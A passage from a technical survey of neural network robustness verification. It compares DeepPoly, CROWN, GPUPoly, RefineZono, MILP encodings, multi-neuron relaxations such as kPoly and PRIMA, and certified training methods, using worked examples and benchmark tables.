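| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | x₁₁ − x₁₂ | x₁₁ − x₁₂ | [1, 4] | [0.25, 4] |

Because x₇ is never negative, the ReLU at x₉ is stable and adds no error. To compare the scores, DeepPoly introduces a new variable for their difference and traces its bounds back to the input. The x₁₀ terms cancel, as before, and the difference is at least 1, which proves that every input in the region gets the same label.

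A verifier can save time by stopping the substitution at an earlier layer and inserting the stored intervals there. But if it stopped at x₅ and x₆, the upper bound of x₇ would be 4, as with interval analysis, instead of 3.

### Max pooling, sigmoid and tanh

For max pooling, DeepPoly checks whether one input's lower bound is above the upper bounds of all the others in the block. If so, the output equals that input, and the rule is exact. Otherwise, the linear lower bound is the input with the highest lower bound, and the upper bound is a constant, the largest upper bound in the block.

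Suppose a max-pooling block has two inputs, a in [1, 3] and b in [0, 2]. DeepPoly bounds its output y by a ≤ y ≤ 3. If a later layer computes y − a, DeepPoly bounds the result by [0, 2], while the true range is [0, 1] and intervals give [−2, 2]. The lower bound is exact because it is written in terms of a, but the upper bound is loose because the constant 3 ignores how y depends on the inputs. As with DeepZ, it is not known how much this imprecision matters on real images, because the tested networks have no max pooling.

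For sigmoid and tanh, DeepPoly uses the same two lines as DeepZ if the input range includes both positive and negative values. If the range is entirely positive, the curve lies above its chord, so DeepPoly uses the chord as a tighter lower line. If the range is entirely negative, it uses the chord as the upper line. On a fully connected sigmoid network with 3,010 hidden units, DeepPoly proved 80% of the properties at ε = 0.03, compared with 23% for DeepZ.

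### Smaller areas and tighter bounds

DeepZ's parallelogram around an unstable ReLU has area u|l|. The area of DeepPoly's triangle is

½ · min(u, |l|) · (u + |l|).

Since u + |l| is at most twice the larger of u and |l|, the area of DeepPoly's triangle is never more than the parallelogram's area, u|l|. The two areas are equal only when u = |l|. For the range [−2, 2], both are 4. For [−0.1, 3.9], the parallelogram has area 0.39 and the triangle has area 0.2, close to the 0.195 of the smallest convex region.

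As with DeepZ's choice of slope, a smaller area at each neuron does not guarantee tighter bounds for the whole network. Consider ReLU(x) − x/3 for x in [−2, 1], whose true minimum is 0. DeepZ's lower line is y ≥ x/3, which gives the exact bound of 0. DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0, which gives a lower bound of only −1/3, even though its triangle has area 1.5 and DeepZ's parallelogram has area 2. An ordinary network can compute this expression by passing x + 2 through a second, stable ReLU. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) constructs a small classifier on which Fast-Lin, whose bounds equal DeepZ's, is exact for every sample of one class despite unstable neurons.

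In the two-pixel network, by contrast, DeepPoly has the better lower bound, 1 against 0.25. Neither method therefore gives tighter bounds on every network.

DeepPoly's bounds can even be looser than interval bounds. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, consider ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. At w = 0, DeepPoly's lower bound of 1 is exact. At w = 0.01, the ReLU's input ranges over [−0.99, 1.01], so DeepPoly switches to the other lower line and the bound drops to 0.01. Interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1 in both cases.

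The literature rarely ranks such methods formally. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) uses one possible definition, in which a domain is more precise than another if it can express all of the other's shapes. By this definition, zonotopes are not more precise than DeepPoly's domain, because they cannot express its triangles. DeepPoly's domain is also not more precise than zonotopes when both describe only the same two variables, because its shape then has at most four sides and cannot express the hexagon from the AI2 example.

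Jovanović and colleagues use a stricter criterion, which requires one method to give tighter bounds than the other on every network. They can prove this for only a few pairs. Among the four relaxations that Balauca and colleagues study, the only such pair is intervals and the zonotope with λ = 0 at unstable neurons, where the zonotope is always at least as tight. The two small examples above show that neither DeepZ nor DeepPoly is tighter than the other on every network.

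DeepPoly is usually tighter than DeepZ. On the eight networks that Jovanović and colleagues tested, the area under DeepPoly's verified robustness curve was 5% to 12% larger than under DeepZ's.

Salman and colleagues explain that DeepPoly and DeepZ both find approximate solutions to a relaxed problem with one line above and one line below each ReLU, and that DeepZ also requires the two lines to be parallel. A linear program that uses all three sides of the smallest triangle is at least as tight as either method if it starts from the same neuron ranges. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a fast method that keeps two inequalities per neuron but chooses one of them more carefully. The paper reports that in almost all cases this method verified more images than the linear program, in much less time, though it took about ten times as long as DeepPoly.

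### CROWN

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed nearly the same method under the name CROWN. They start from Fast-Lin and let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. Any lower line y ≥ ax with a between 0 and 1 is sound, and CROWN chooses 0 or 1 by the same area criterion as DeepPoly. (The later verifier α,β-CROWN optimises these slopes instead.)

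Balauca and colleagues call DeepPoly and CROWN mathematically identical. For ReLU networks this is true except when u = |l|, where the published CROWN rule uses y ≥ x and DeepPoly uses y ≥ 0. Both choices leave the same area. The two-pixel network contains such a tie. With CROWN's choice, x₇ is at least x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, so its lower bound is −2. The next ReLU becomes unstable, the lower bound on the difference between the scores falls to −1, and the proof fails. Exact ties are unlikely with the weights of a trained network, but the example shows that the choice of line can decide whether a proof succeeds.

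The methods also differ on sigmoid and tanh. If the input range includes zero, CROWN draws its upper line from the left end of the curve so that it touches the curve again further right. It draws its lower line from the right end so that it touches the curve again further left. For the sigmoid on [−1, 1], the vertical distance between these lines is about 0.009, compared with 0.069 for the lines of DeepPoly and DeepZ.

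Zhang and colleagues measured the largest radius that each method could certify, averaged over the correctly classified images among 100 test images. All the networks were fully connected, and the certificate for each image ruled out only one randomly chosen wrong class. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average L∞ radius rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. The time per image roughly doubled, from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds on the MNIST network and from 9 to 17 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network. Fast-Lin is faster partly because its parallel lines give an expression's upper and lower bounds the same coefficients, which it has to compute only once.

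### DeepZ and DeepPoly on convolutional networks

Singh and colleagues ran parallel versions of both verifiers on the same images. The table shows DeepPoly's results on the large DiffAI-trained networks beside the DeepZ results given earlier.

| Dataset | Network | ε | DeepZ verified | DeepPoly verified | DeepZ time (s) | DeepPoly time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 | 50 |
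| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 | 61 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 | 88 |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 | 400 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 | 322 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 | 331 |

DeepPoly's advantage appears mainly at larger radii, where more ReLUs are unstable. At smaller radii the two are about equal, and DeepPoly takes 3 to 10 times as long.

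In some of the DeepPoly paper's experiments, DeepZ certified more images than DeepPoly, although the paper states that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors. On ConvBig at ε = 0.2, DeepZ certified a larger share of the same images, so it must have certified at least one that DeepPoly did not. DeepZ also certified slightly more on the DiffAI-trained ConvSmall networks, at radii up to 0.1 on MNIST and at 0.008 on CIFAR-10. Since both methods are sound, a user can run DeepZ first and try DeepPoly only on the images DeepZ fails to certify.

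On fully connected networks, DeepPoly was more precise and faster than DeepZ. On an undefended MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units, it proved 69% of the properties at ε = 0.01, compared with 46% for DeepZ, and ran up to four times faster. Singh and colleagues attribute DeepPoly's slower times on convolutional networks to sparsity. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others, and DeepZ's representation exploits this better than DeepPoly's.

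### Rotated images

An L∞ ball does not cover rotation, which can change many pixels by large amounts but only in a coordinated way. Singh and colleagues extended DeepPoly to handle an attacker who first changes each pixel by up to ε and then rotates the image by any angle in a given range.

The DeepPoly paper's rotation program computes each pixel of the new image by finding the position it came from in the old image and averaging the pixels around that position, giving closer ones more weight. The verifier runs this program with intervals for the pixel values and the angle. The result is a box that contains every rotated image those intervals allow, and DeepPoly analyses the network on that box.

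For a wide range of angles, a single box is far too large. It allows each pixel to take any value that pixel has at some angle, independently of the others, so it contains many images that are not rotations of the original. The verifier splits the range into batches and certifies each one separately, which covers every angle if all the batches pass. Within a batch, it can split the range further, compute a box for each part, and enclose these boxes in one box for DeepPoly.

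The experiment used one image of a three, a fully connected network with 610 hidden units, ε = 0.001 and angles from −45 to 65 degrees.

| Batches | Parts per batch | Time for the boxes | Time for DeepPoly | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The second attempt used a precise box, but it failed because no single box can describe 110 degrees of rotation well. The third failed because interval analysis of the rotation program is loose even over half a degree, so the proof needed both kinds of splitting.

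This result shows that the method can work, but one image on a small network is little evidence of how often it succeeds. The number of batches also makes the method slow on larger networks. At DeepPoly's 50 seconds per run on ConvBig, 220 batches would take about three hours per image.

### The cost of going forward and going back

For a network with L layers of N neurons, interval analysis takes time proportional to LN² and DeepPoly takes time proportional to L²N³, according to a poster by Serre, Müller and colleagues. To bound the N neurons of layer k, DeepPoly carries N expressions back through all k − 1 earlier layers, which takes about kN³ multiplications. Summing over all layers gives L²N³. DeepZ has the same worst case because its number of generators grows.

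On the MNIST ConvBig network, DeepZ needs about 9.5 billion multiplications if every ReLU is stable and about 430 billion if every one is unstable. DeepPoly needs about 156 billion in either case, because it traces an upper and a lower bound back from every neuron. DiffAI training leaves few unstable ReLUs, which favours DeepZ.

These counts include multiplications by zero and do not reliably predict running times. For ConvSmall, the same calculation gives DeepPoly fewer multiplications than DeepZ even if every ReLU is stable, yet DeepPoly was slower on every version of that network.

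Back-substitution needs less memory than DeepZ, which must hold all the generators of a layer at once. These can take gigabytes. DeepPoly permanently stores only the network's weights and, for each ReLU, an interval and the coefficients of two lines. It can trace neurons back in small groups and discard each group's expressions once it has computed the bounds.

CROWN-IBP, a variant of CROWN that needs less computation, uses interval analysis to find the ranges of the hidden neurons and back-substitutes only from the output. The computation grows linearly with depth, as Balauca and colleagues note, but the looser ranges make more ReLUs appear unstable.

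### GPUPoly

In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) moved DeepPoly's analysis to graphics processors, which can perform thousands of multiplications at once. Their verifier, GPUPoly, writes the expressions for many neurons as the rows of one matrix. It traces them back through an affine layer by multiplying this matrix by the layer's weight matrix.

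GPUPoly avoids most multiplications by zero in convolutional layers by computing each neuron's dependence set, the block of earlier neurons that can influence it. If the block is W neurons wide in one layer and that layer has filters of width f and stride s, the block in the layer before is (W − 1)s + f wide. A neuron in the fourth convolutional layer of ConvBig depends on a block 4 neurons wide in the third layer, 6 in the second, 14 in the first and 16 in the image. Its expression therefore involves at most 6,272 of the 25,088 neurons in the first layer, and GPUPoly stores only their coefficients.

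GPUPoly also skips unnecessary back-substitution. It first runs interval analysis to find stable ReLUs. The ReLU rule is already exact for these, so a tighter input range would not improve the result. GPUPoly traces back only the remaining neurons and drops each one as soon as its bounds show that it is stable.

On 500 test images per network, GPUPoly certified as many as the CPU-based DeepPoly. The median time on an ordinarily trained MNIST ConvSuper fell from 271 seconds to 0.27 seconds, a factor of about 1,000. On DiffAI-trained convolutional networks, the times fell by factors of about 22,000 to 68,000. These speedups are larger partly because interval analysis already shows that most ReLUs in these networks are stable, so GPUPoly can skip most of the work.

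The next table gives results on larger samples of 10,000 images for the first three networks and 1,000 for the residual networks (ResNets). The two columns just before the time column show the number of certified images.

| Network | Training | ε | Correctly classified | CROWN-IBP | GPUPoly | GPUPoly median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 | 0.5 ms |
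| MNIST ConvSuper | ordinary | 0.031 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.031 | 4,599 | 1,654 | 2,650 | 0.7 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | PGD | 0.002 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18 | DiffAI | 0.031 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 17 ms |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet34 | DiffAI | 0.031 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 35 ms |

The DeepZ experiments had tested ConvSuper only after DiffAI training. With ordinary training, GPUPoly certified 90% of the correctly classified images, but at a radius of 0.031 instead of 0.1. CROWN-IBP certified none of them, so GPUPoly's success on this network depended on its tighter ranges for hidden neurons.

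Training affects the results as much as the verifier does. GPUPoly certified 91% of the correctly classified images on its ConvBig at ε = 0.3, while the 2019 experiments with DeepPoly reached 43% on the same architecture at the same radius. GPUPoly's bounds are no tighter than DeepPoly's, so the improvement must come mainly from differently trained weights. On ResNet18, GPUPoly's median time was about 23,000 times longer after PGD training than after DiffAI training, even though the PGD-trained network was tested at a much smaller radius. But the DiffAI-trained ResNet18 classified 37% of the images correctly, and the PGD-trained one 82%. ResNet34, the largest network in the test with almost a million neurons, classified 36% correctly, and GPUPoly certified 23% of all images on it.

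## RefineZono: combining zonotope bounds with exact solvers

When DeepZ fails to prove an image robust, a slower method can sometimes succeed. Singh and colleagues built RefineZono for these cases. It runs DeepZ, but after selected layers it uses an optimisation solver to compute tighter ranges for some neurons. DeepZ then continues from those ranges. On convolutional networks, the solver is fast enough for only a few layers, which limits how much it can help.

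### Encoding a ReLU for a solver

A linear program asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression whose variables satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. To bound the difference between two scores, the verifier makes every pixel and every neuron a variable. It gives each pixel its interval and writes each affine layer as equations. Stable ReLUs are equations too. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, it uses the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region around the graph:

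y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Rüdiger Ehlers proposed this triangle relaxation in 2017. If the smallest possible difference between the correct class's score and the rival's is positive, the correct class scores higher on every image in the perturbation set. If not, the solver may have found a point inside the triangles that no real image produces.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, remove the spurious points with one extra variable per unstable neuron. The variable a must be 0 or 1, and the constraints are

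y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the third constraint forces y = 0, and the second then requires x ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = x, and the first requires x ≥ 0. These are the two branches of the ReLU, so the encoding is exact.

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. With n unstable neurons there are 2ⁿ ways to set the binary variables. The solver avoids trying them all by first letting each binary variable a take any value from 0 to 1. The third constraint requires a ≥ y/u, and the fourth requires a ≤ 1 − (y − x)/|l|. A suitable a exists when y/u ≤ 1 − (y − x)/|l|, which rearranges to the triangle's upper bound on y. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a full proof that the relaxed encoding is exactly the triangle. The solver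 can therefore bound a whole group of cases with one linear program and discard the group if the bound proves the property.

### How tighter ranges shrink both problems

Both encodings use l and u, so the verifier has to compute them beforehand. The triangle's area is u|l|/2, so tightening a range from [−1.5, 1] to [−1, 1] reduces the area from 0.75 to 0.5. If the tighter range no longer includes both signs, the neuron is stable, so the triangle becomes a line, the binary variable disappears, and the number of cases in the MILP halves.

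When Tjeng and colleagues tested their verifier, MIPVerify, the number of unstable ReLUs predicted verification time better than the size of the network did. They compared two MNIST networks at ε = 0.1 that had the same convolutional architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but different training. The network trained with Wong and Kolter's certified method had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs, and verifying an image took 3.5 seconds. The network trained with PGD had 546, and verifying an image took 136 seconds. A certifiably trained network ten times as large had 312 unstable ReLUs and took 46 seconds per image.

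Another test on the smaller certifiably trained network replaced l and u with the symmetric bounds −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u. Earlier MILP verifiers had used such bounds. The average time rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

When the solver finishes, it gives the exact share of images that an attacker can make the network misclassify, including those the network already gets wrong. On the same network at ε = 0.1, this share was 4.38%. PGD attacks had found 4.11%, and Wong and Kolter's bounds had put it at no more than 5.82%. At large radii, both attacks and relaxations can be far from the exact share. For a version trained and tested at ε = 0.4, the exact share was 48.98%, while PGD found 39.22% and the earlier bound was 62.49%.

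### RefineZono's procedure

RefineZono goes through the network layer by layer, like DeepZ. After an affine step, DeepZ computes a range [l, u] for each neuron. The solver then uses an encoding of the network up to that point to find the minimum and maximum of selected neurons. These refined bounds replace l and u in DeepZ's formulas for the slope λ and the error term μ.

If the refined interval shows that the neuron is stable, the ReLU adds no error. Otherwise, the parallelogram is smaller. RefineZono also stores the refined interval beside the neuron's zonotope expression and uses that interval in later solver calls.

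The user chooses how many layers use the exact encoding, how many use the triangle relaxation, and how many use no solver. RefineZono uses the exact encoding on the earliest layers because it becomes harder to solve with every layer it covers. The first affine layer needs no refinement because DeepZ's ranges are already exact there.

Even within a layer, refining every neuron can take too long. RefineZono skips neurons that DeepZ has shown are never positive, because their ReLUs always output 0. It ranks the others twice, once by the width of their range and once by the sum of their absolute weights into the next affine layer. It then adds the two ranks and gives the top neurons a full time limit and the next group a shorter one. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid bound, but it may be loose. To test the ranking, Singh and colleagues reversed it on a fully connected network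 with nine layers of 200 neurons. The running time barely changed, but RefineZono certified two fewer images, which is weak evidence that the ranking helps.

RefineZono's worked example is the two-input network mentioned earlier, with both inputs in [0, 1], on which DeepZ's lower bound for the score difference is −0.45. The first layer computes x₅ = x₁ + x₂ and x₆ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the second computes x₇ = x₅ − x₆ + 1 and x₈ = x₅ − x₆ − 1. DeepZ puts x₇ in [0.5, 3] and x₈ in [−1.5, 1]. But x₅ − x₆ is always the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂, so it is never negative. The MILP solver encodes the ReLU exactly, so it raises the lower bounds of x₇ and x₈ to 1 and −1. At the ReLU of x₈, λ changes from 0.4 to 0.5 and μ from 0.3 to 0.25. A linear program for the last layer then shows that the correct score is at least 3.25 and the other at most 3, which proves the label.

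This proof depends on the solver's intervals. With the refined slope, the zonotope expressions alone would give a lower bound of −0.75 on the difference, which is worse than before, even though the parallelogram is smaller. The verifier could also prove this example without a solver, since interval analysis gives a lower bound of 0.25 if the scores are subtracted first.

If the last layer's bounds do not prove robustness, RefineZono can encode the whole network as a MILP using the ranges it has computed. This makes the method complete, but it finishes in reasonable time only on small networks.

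### Results on small and convolutional networks

Singh and colleagues tested complete verification on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons, at ε = 0.03. They compared DeepZ's ranges with those MIPVerify uses, which come from interval analysis or linear programs. All the variants proved the same 85% of images robust. Verification took an average of 28 seconds with DeepZ's ranges, 35 with linear programs and 123 with intervals. They reimplemented MIPVerify's approach themselves, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of the ranges.

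The other complete test used a network from the aircraft collision avoidance system on which Katz and colleagues had tested Reluplex. The network has only five inputs, so Singh and colleagues could divide the input region into 6,300 smaller ones and verify each. This took 227 seconds in total, less than a quarter of the time taken by Neurify, the fastest earlier verifier.

On larger networks, they used RefineZono as an incomplete verifier. The table shows results for the convolutional networks as percentages of the correctly classified images among the first 100.

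| Network | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono | RefineZono time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 7% | 13% | 21% | 748 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 80% | 193 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 665 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.03 | 17% | 21% | 21% | 550 s |

RefineZono tripled DeepZ's verified robustness on the undefended ConvSmall, but took more than 500 times as long. On the other three networks it gained at most four percentage points. One reason is that convolutional layers have too many candidate neurons, so Singh and colleagues refined only the fully connected layers at the end. The bounds entering those layers already include DeepZ's errors from the convolutional layers. On ConvSuper, they used only linear programming even for the fully connected layers. The gains were larger on fully connected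 networks without a defence, where the solver could start at the second layer. On one such network with 610 neurons, verified robustness rose from 31% with DeepZ to 67%.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

If exact encodings are too slow for most layers, an alternative is to use linear programs for every layer. Salman and colleagues computed the best result this approach could give. Starting at the first layer, they solved two linear programs per neuron to find its minimum and maximum, and used these ranges to build the triangles for the next layer. They then solved a linear program for each difference between scores. The calculation took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

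No verifier that bounds each ReLU separately with straight lines can do better. DeepZ's parallelogram and DeepPoly's region both contain the triangle for the same range, and a looser range only makes these regions larger. Salman and colleagues also prove that methods based on the dual problem have the same limit, which they call the convex relaxation barrier.

The next table shows how far this limit is from the truth on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The MILP column gives the share of images that an exact solver proved robust in at most an hour per image. Wong and Kolter's bounds are the same as DeepZ's.

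| Training | ε | Wong and Kolter | Best single-neuron bounds | MILP | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| certified | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 86.6% |

On the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.1, at least 27% of all test images are robust, but DeepZ, DeepPoly and all similar methods are unable to certify them. With certified training this share is only about 3%, so the barrier matters much less for networks trained to be verifiable. These networks are small and fully connected. Salman and colleagues found a similar gap for convolutional networks, but they compared certified radii with PGD attacks on only ten images per dataset.

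RefineZono can pass the barrier in the layers where it uses the exact encoding. Where it uses only linear programs, it cannot.

### Relaxing two neurons together

The barrier exists because each triangle depends only on the range of one neuron, and the ranges together describe a box. The inputs to a layer's ReLUs usually fill only part of that box. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) gets tighter constraints by accounting for the unfilled part. Its example has the same first layer as the two-pixel network, with x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂ for pixels between −1 and 1.

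Each of x₃ and x₄ ranges over [−2, 2], but they cannot both be 2. Their possible values form the diamond |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2, which has half the area of the box [−2, 2]².

The upper edges of the separate triangles for x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄) add up to x₅ + x₆ ≤ x₁ + 2, which gives x₇ = x₅ + x₆ an upper bound of 3, as with DeepZ and DeepPoly. A linear program with both triangles cannot improve this bound because it allows x₅ = x₆ = 1.5 when x₃ = x₄ = 1, although the ReLUs then output 1 each.

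The diamond leads to a better constraint. Since 2·ReLU(x) = x + |x|,

2x₅ + 2x₆ − x₃ − x₄ = |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2.

Because x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, this simplifies to x₅ + x₆ ≤ x₁ + 1. The right-hand side is at most 2, which is the true maximum of x₇. The constraint involves both neurons, so separate triangles cannot express it.

For a group of k ReLUs, Singh and colleagues first enclose the inputs by bounding every sum in which each input has the coefficient −1, 0 or 1. This gives 8 constraints for two neurons and 26 for three. They then split this region by the signs of the inputs into up to 2ᵏ pieces. All k ReLUs are affine on each piece, so the outputs there are exact. The smallest convex shape around all the pieces gives the joint constraints, which a linear program uses together with the triangles.

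Their verifier, kPoly, applies this to DeepPoly. On the fully connected network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the volume of the box around the ten output scores fell from 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with single neurons to 5.1 × 10⁷ with pairs and 3.0 × 10⁵ with groups of three. The average side of the box fell from about 29 to 5.9 and then 3.5.

### kPoly and PRIMA on convolutional networks

Computing the smallest convex shape becomes very slow as groups of ReLUs grow. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) reports that it takes several minutes for each group of four. The PRIMA verifier adds the ReLU outputs one at a time, so most of the computation happens in fewer dimensions. The resulting shape may be slightly too large but is never too small, and computing it for four ReLUs takes less than 50 milliseconds. PRIMA uses the saved time to process many overlapping groups of three.

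The next table shows how many of the first 1,000 images in each test set were certified. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab published the figures for PRIMA and the upper bound on MNIST ConvSmall.

| Network | Training | ε | Correct | DeepPoly | RefineZono | kPoly | PRIMA | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 980 | 158 | 179 | 347 | 598 | 746 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 711 | 648 | 736 | 775 | 804 |
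| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | PGD | 2/255 | 630 | 359 | 347 | 399 | 446 | 482 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 631 | 421 | 305 | 459 | 483 | 613 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | certified | 8/255 | 290 | 243 | 243 | 245 | 249 | 290 |

RefineZono certified fewer images than plain DeepPoly on three of the five networks. Solving the last layers precisely did not make up for DeepZ's looser bounds in the convolutional layers. It was also slow, taking 285 seconds per image on MNIST ConvBig, compared with 40 for kPoly and 11 for PRIMA on other hardware.

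In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect of joint constraints, kPoly certified 20 of the first 100 images for MNIST ConvSmall with triangles alone and 35 with joint constraints. kPoly normally groups the neurons with the largest triangles, but it still certified 34 images with random groups, so the choice of groups hardly mattered here. PRIMA's results are harder to attribute to one cause because on convolutional networks it also encodes some neurons in the last layers exactly.

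PRIMA also handles sigmoid and tanh. On an undefended ConvSmall with tanh, it certified 30 of 100 MNIST images at ε = 0.005, while DeepPoly certified 16.

Müller and colleagues also compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, a verifier that divides the problem into cases and runs entirely on a GPU. They used two other CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images for each. PRIMA certified 57 images on the first network, compared with 43 for β-CROWN. On the second, PRIMA certified 43 and β-CROWN certified 46. PRIMA's linear programs ran on a CPU, which distorts the speed comparison.

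### What joint relaxations cannot express

Grouping unstable neurons doesn't help when a layer has only one. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle relaxation and kPoly's method both give an upper bound of 1.5. Adding the constraint that the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂ gives the exact bound of 1. This constraint relates the output to x₂ directly, not just to the difference x₁ − x₂. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* similarly overcomes the single-neuron limit by relaxing each ReLU as a function of all the inputs to its affine step.

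Mao and colleagues then show that even a joint relaxation of an entire layer cannot always give exact bounds. They construct a network that defeats the strongest layer-by-layer method, which computes the smallest convex shape containing each layer's reachable points. After the first ReLU layer, the reachable points (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two line segments that extend from it to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum is 1. Any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the expression is 0. The network never reaches this point, but the relaxation includes it and so cannot prove a lower bound above 0.

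Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Considering several layers together doesn't remove the problem unless the relaxation covers the entire network, because one can insert identity layers between the two halves of the example. Mao and colleagues call this the universal convex barrier and show that it also applies to sigmoid and tanh. They checked all their proofs in the proof language Lean.

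Joint relaxations are still more powerful than separate ones. Every continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a ReLU network that the strongest layerwise relaxation bounds exactly. With single-neuron relaxations, no such network exists even for the maximum of two inputs. The construction requires knowing the exact bounds in advance, so it doesn't provide a practical verifier.

The advantage carries over to branch and bound, which splits a problem into subproblems until it can settle each one. Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layerwise relaxation never needs more subproblems in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation, and needs exponentially fewer in one constructed example. Each subproblem takes longer with the stronger relaxation, though, so it matters which neurons a verifier treats more precisely. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*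 (2026) proposes computing joint bounds for only a small, heuristically chosen subset of neurons. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) addresses which ReLUs should get a binary variable in MILP solvers.

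## DiffAI and interval training: building networks that are easy to certify

Training often affects the number of certified images more than the choice of verifier does. Certified training runs an abstract transformer at every training step and adjusts the weights so that the transformer's bounds become tight enough for a proof.

### Turning a bound into a training loss

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on a labelled image and that software can differentiate with respect to the weights. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. For an image x with correct class y, it is

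L(x) = ln(1 + Σ exp(−(f_y(x) − f_j(x)))),

where the sum runs over all the other classes j. The loss is small when the correct score is well above the others.

A robust network should have a small loss on every image in the perturbation set, so training should ideally minimise the largest of these losses. Computing that maximum is as hard as exact verification. PGD training replaces it with the loss on an image found by an attack, which can't be above the maximum. Certified training replaces it with a number that can't be below the maximum. The procedure for each training image is:

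1. Enclose the perturbation set in a shape and push it through the layers with abstract transformers.
2. Compute a lower bound m_j on the difference f_y − f_j for every other class j.
3. Compute the loss from these bounds, L_ver = ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)).
4. Differentiate L_ver with respect to the weights, and change them slightly in the direction that reduces it.

L_ver is an upper bound because the true score differences are never below the m_j, and larger differences give a smaller loss. An L_ver below ln 2, about 0.69, also proves that the network is robust on the image, because L_ver would be at least ln 2 if any m_j were zero or negative.

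Step 4 needs no special technique because an abstract transformer is a short calculation with the weights. The interval rule multiplies the centre by W and the radius by |W|, and standard machine learning software can differentiate both operations.

### DiffAI and interval bound propagation

Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev introduced one of the first such systems, DiffAI (short for "differentiable abstract interpretation"), in 2018. According to Ayers and colleagues, DiffAI draws a box around the final shape and computes the loss at the corner furthest from the correct answer. It multiplies this loss by a chosen factor and adds it to the ordinary loss and a regularisation term.

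DiffAI can propagate either boxes or hybrid zonotopes. Hybrid zonotopes take less computation to train with than DeepZ because their number of noise symbols doesn't grow with depth. One variant, hBox, applies the interval rule at unstable ReLUs and treats stable ones exactly.

DeepZ certified up to 97% of MNIST images on large networks trained with DiffAI. DiffAI's results on CIFAR-10 were much weaker. GPUPoly certified only about a quarter of the test images at ε = 8/255 on a DiffAI-trained ConvBig.

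Gowal and colleagues simplified the approach in the same year. Their method, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses only intervals and bounds the score differences directly. It minimises

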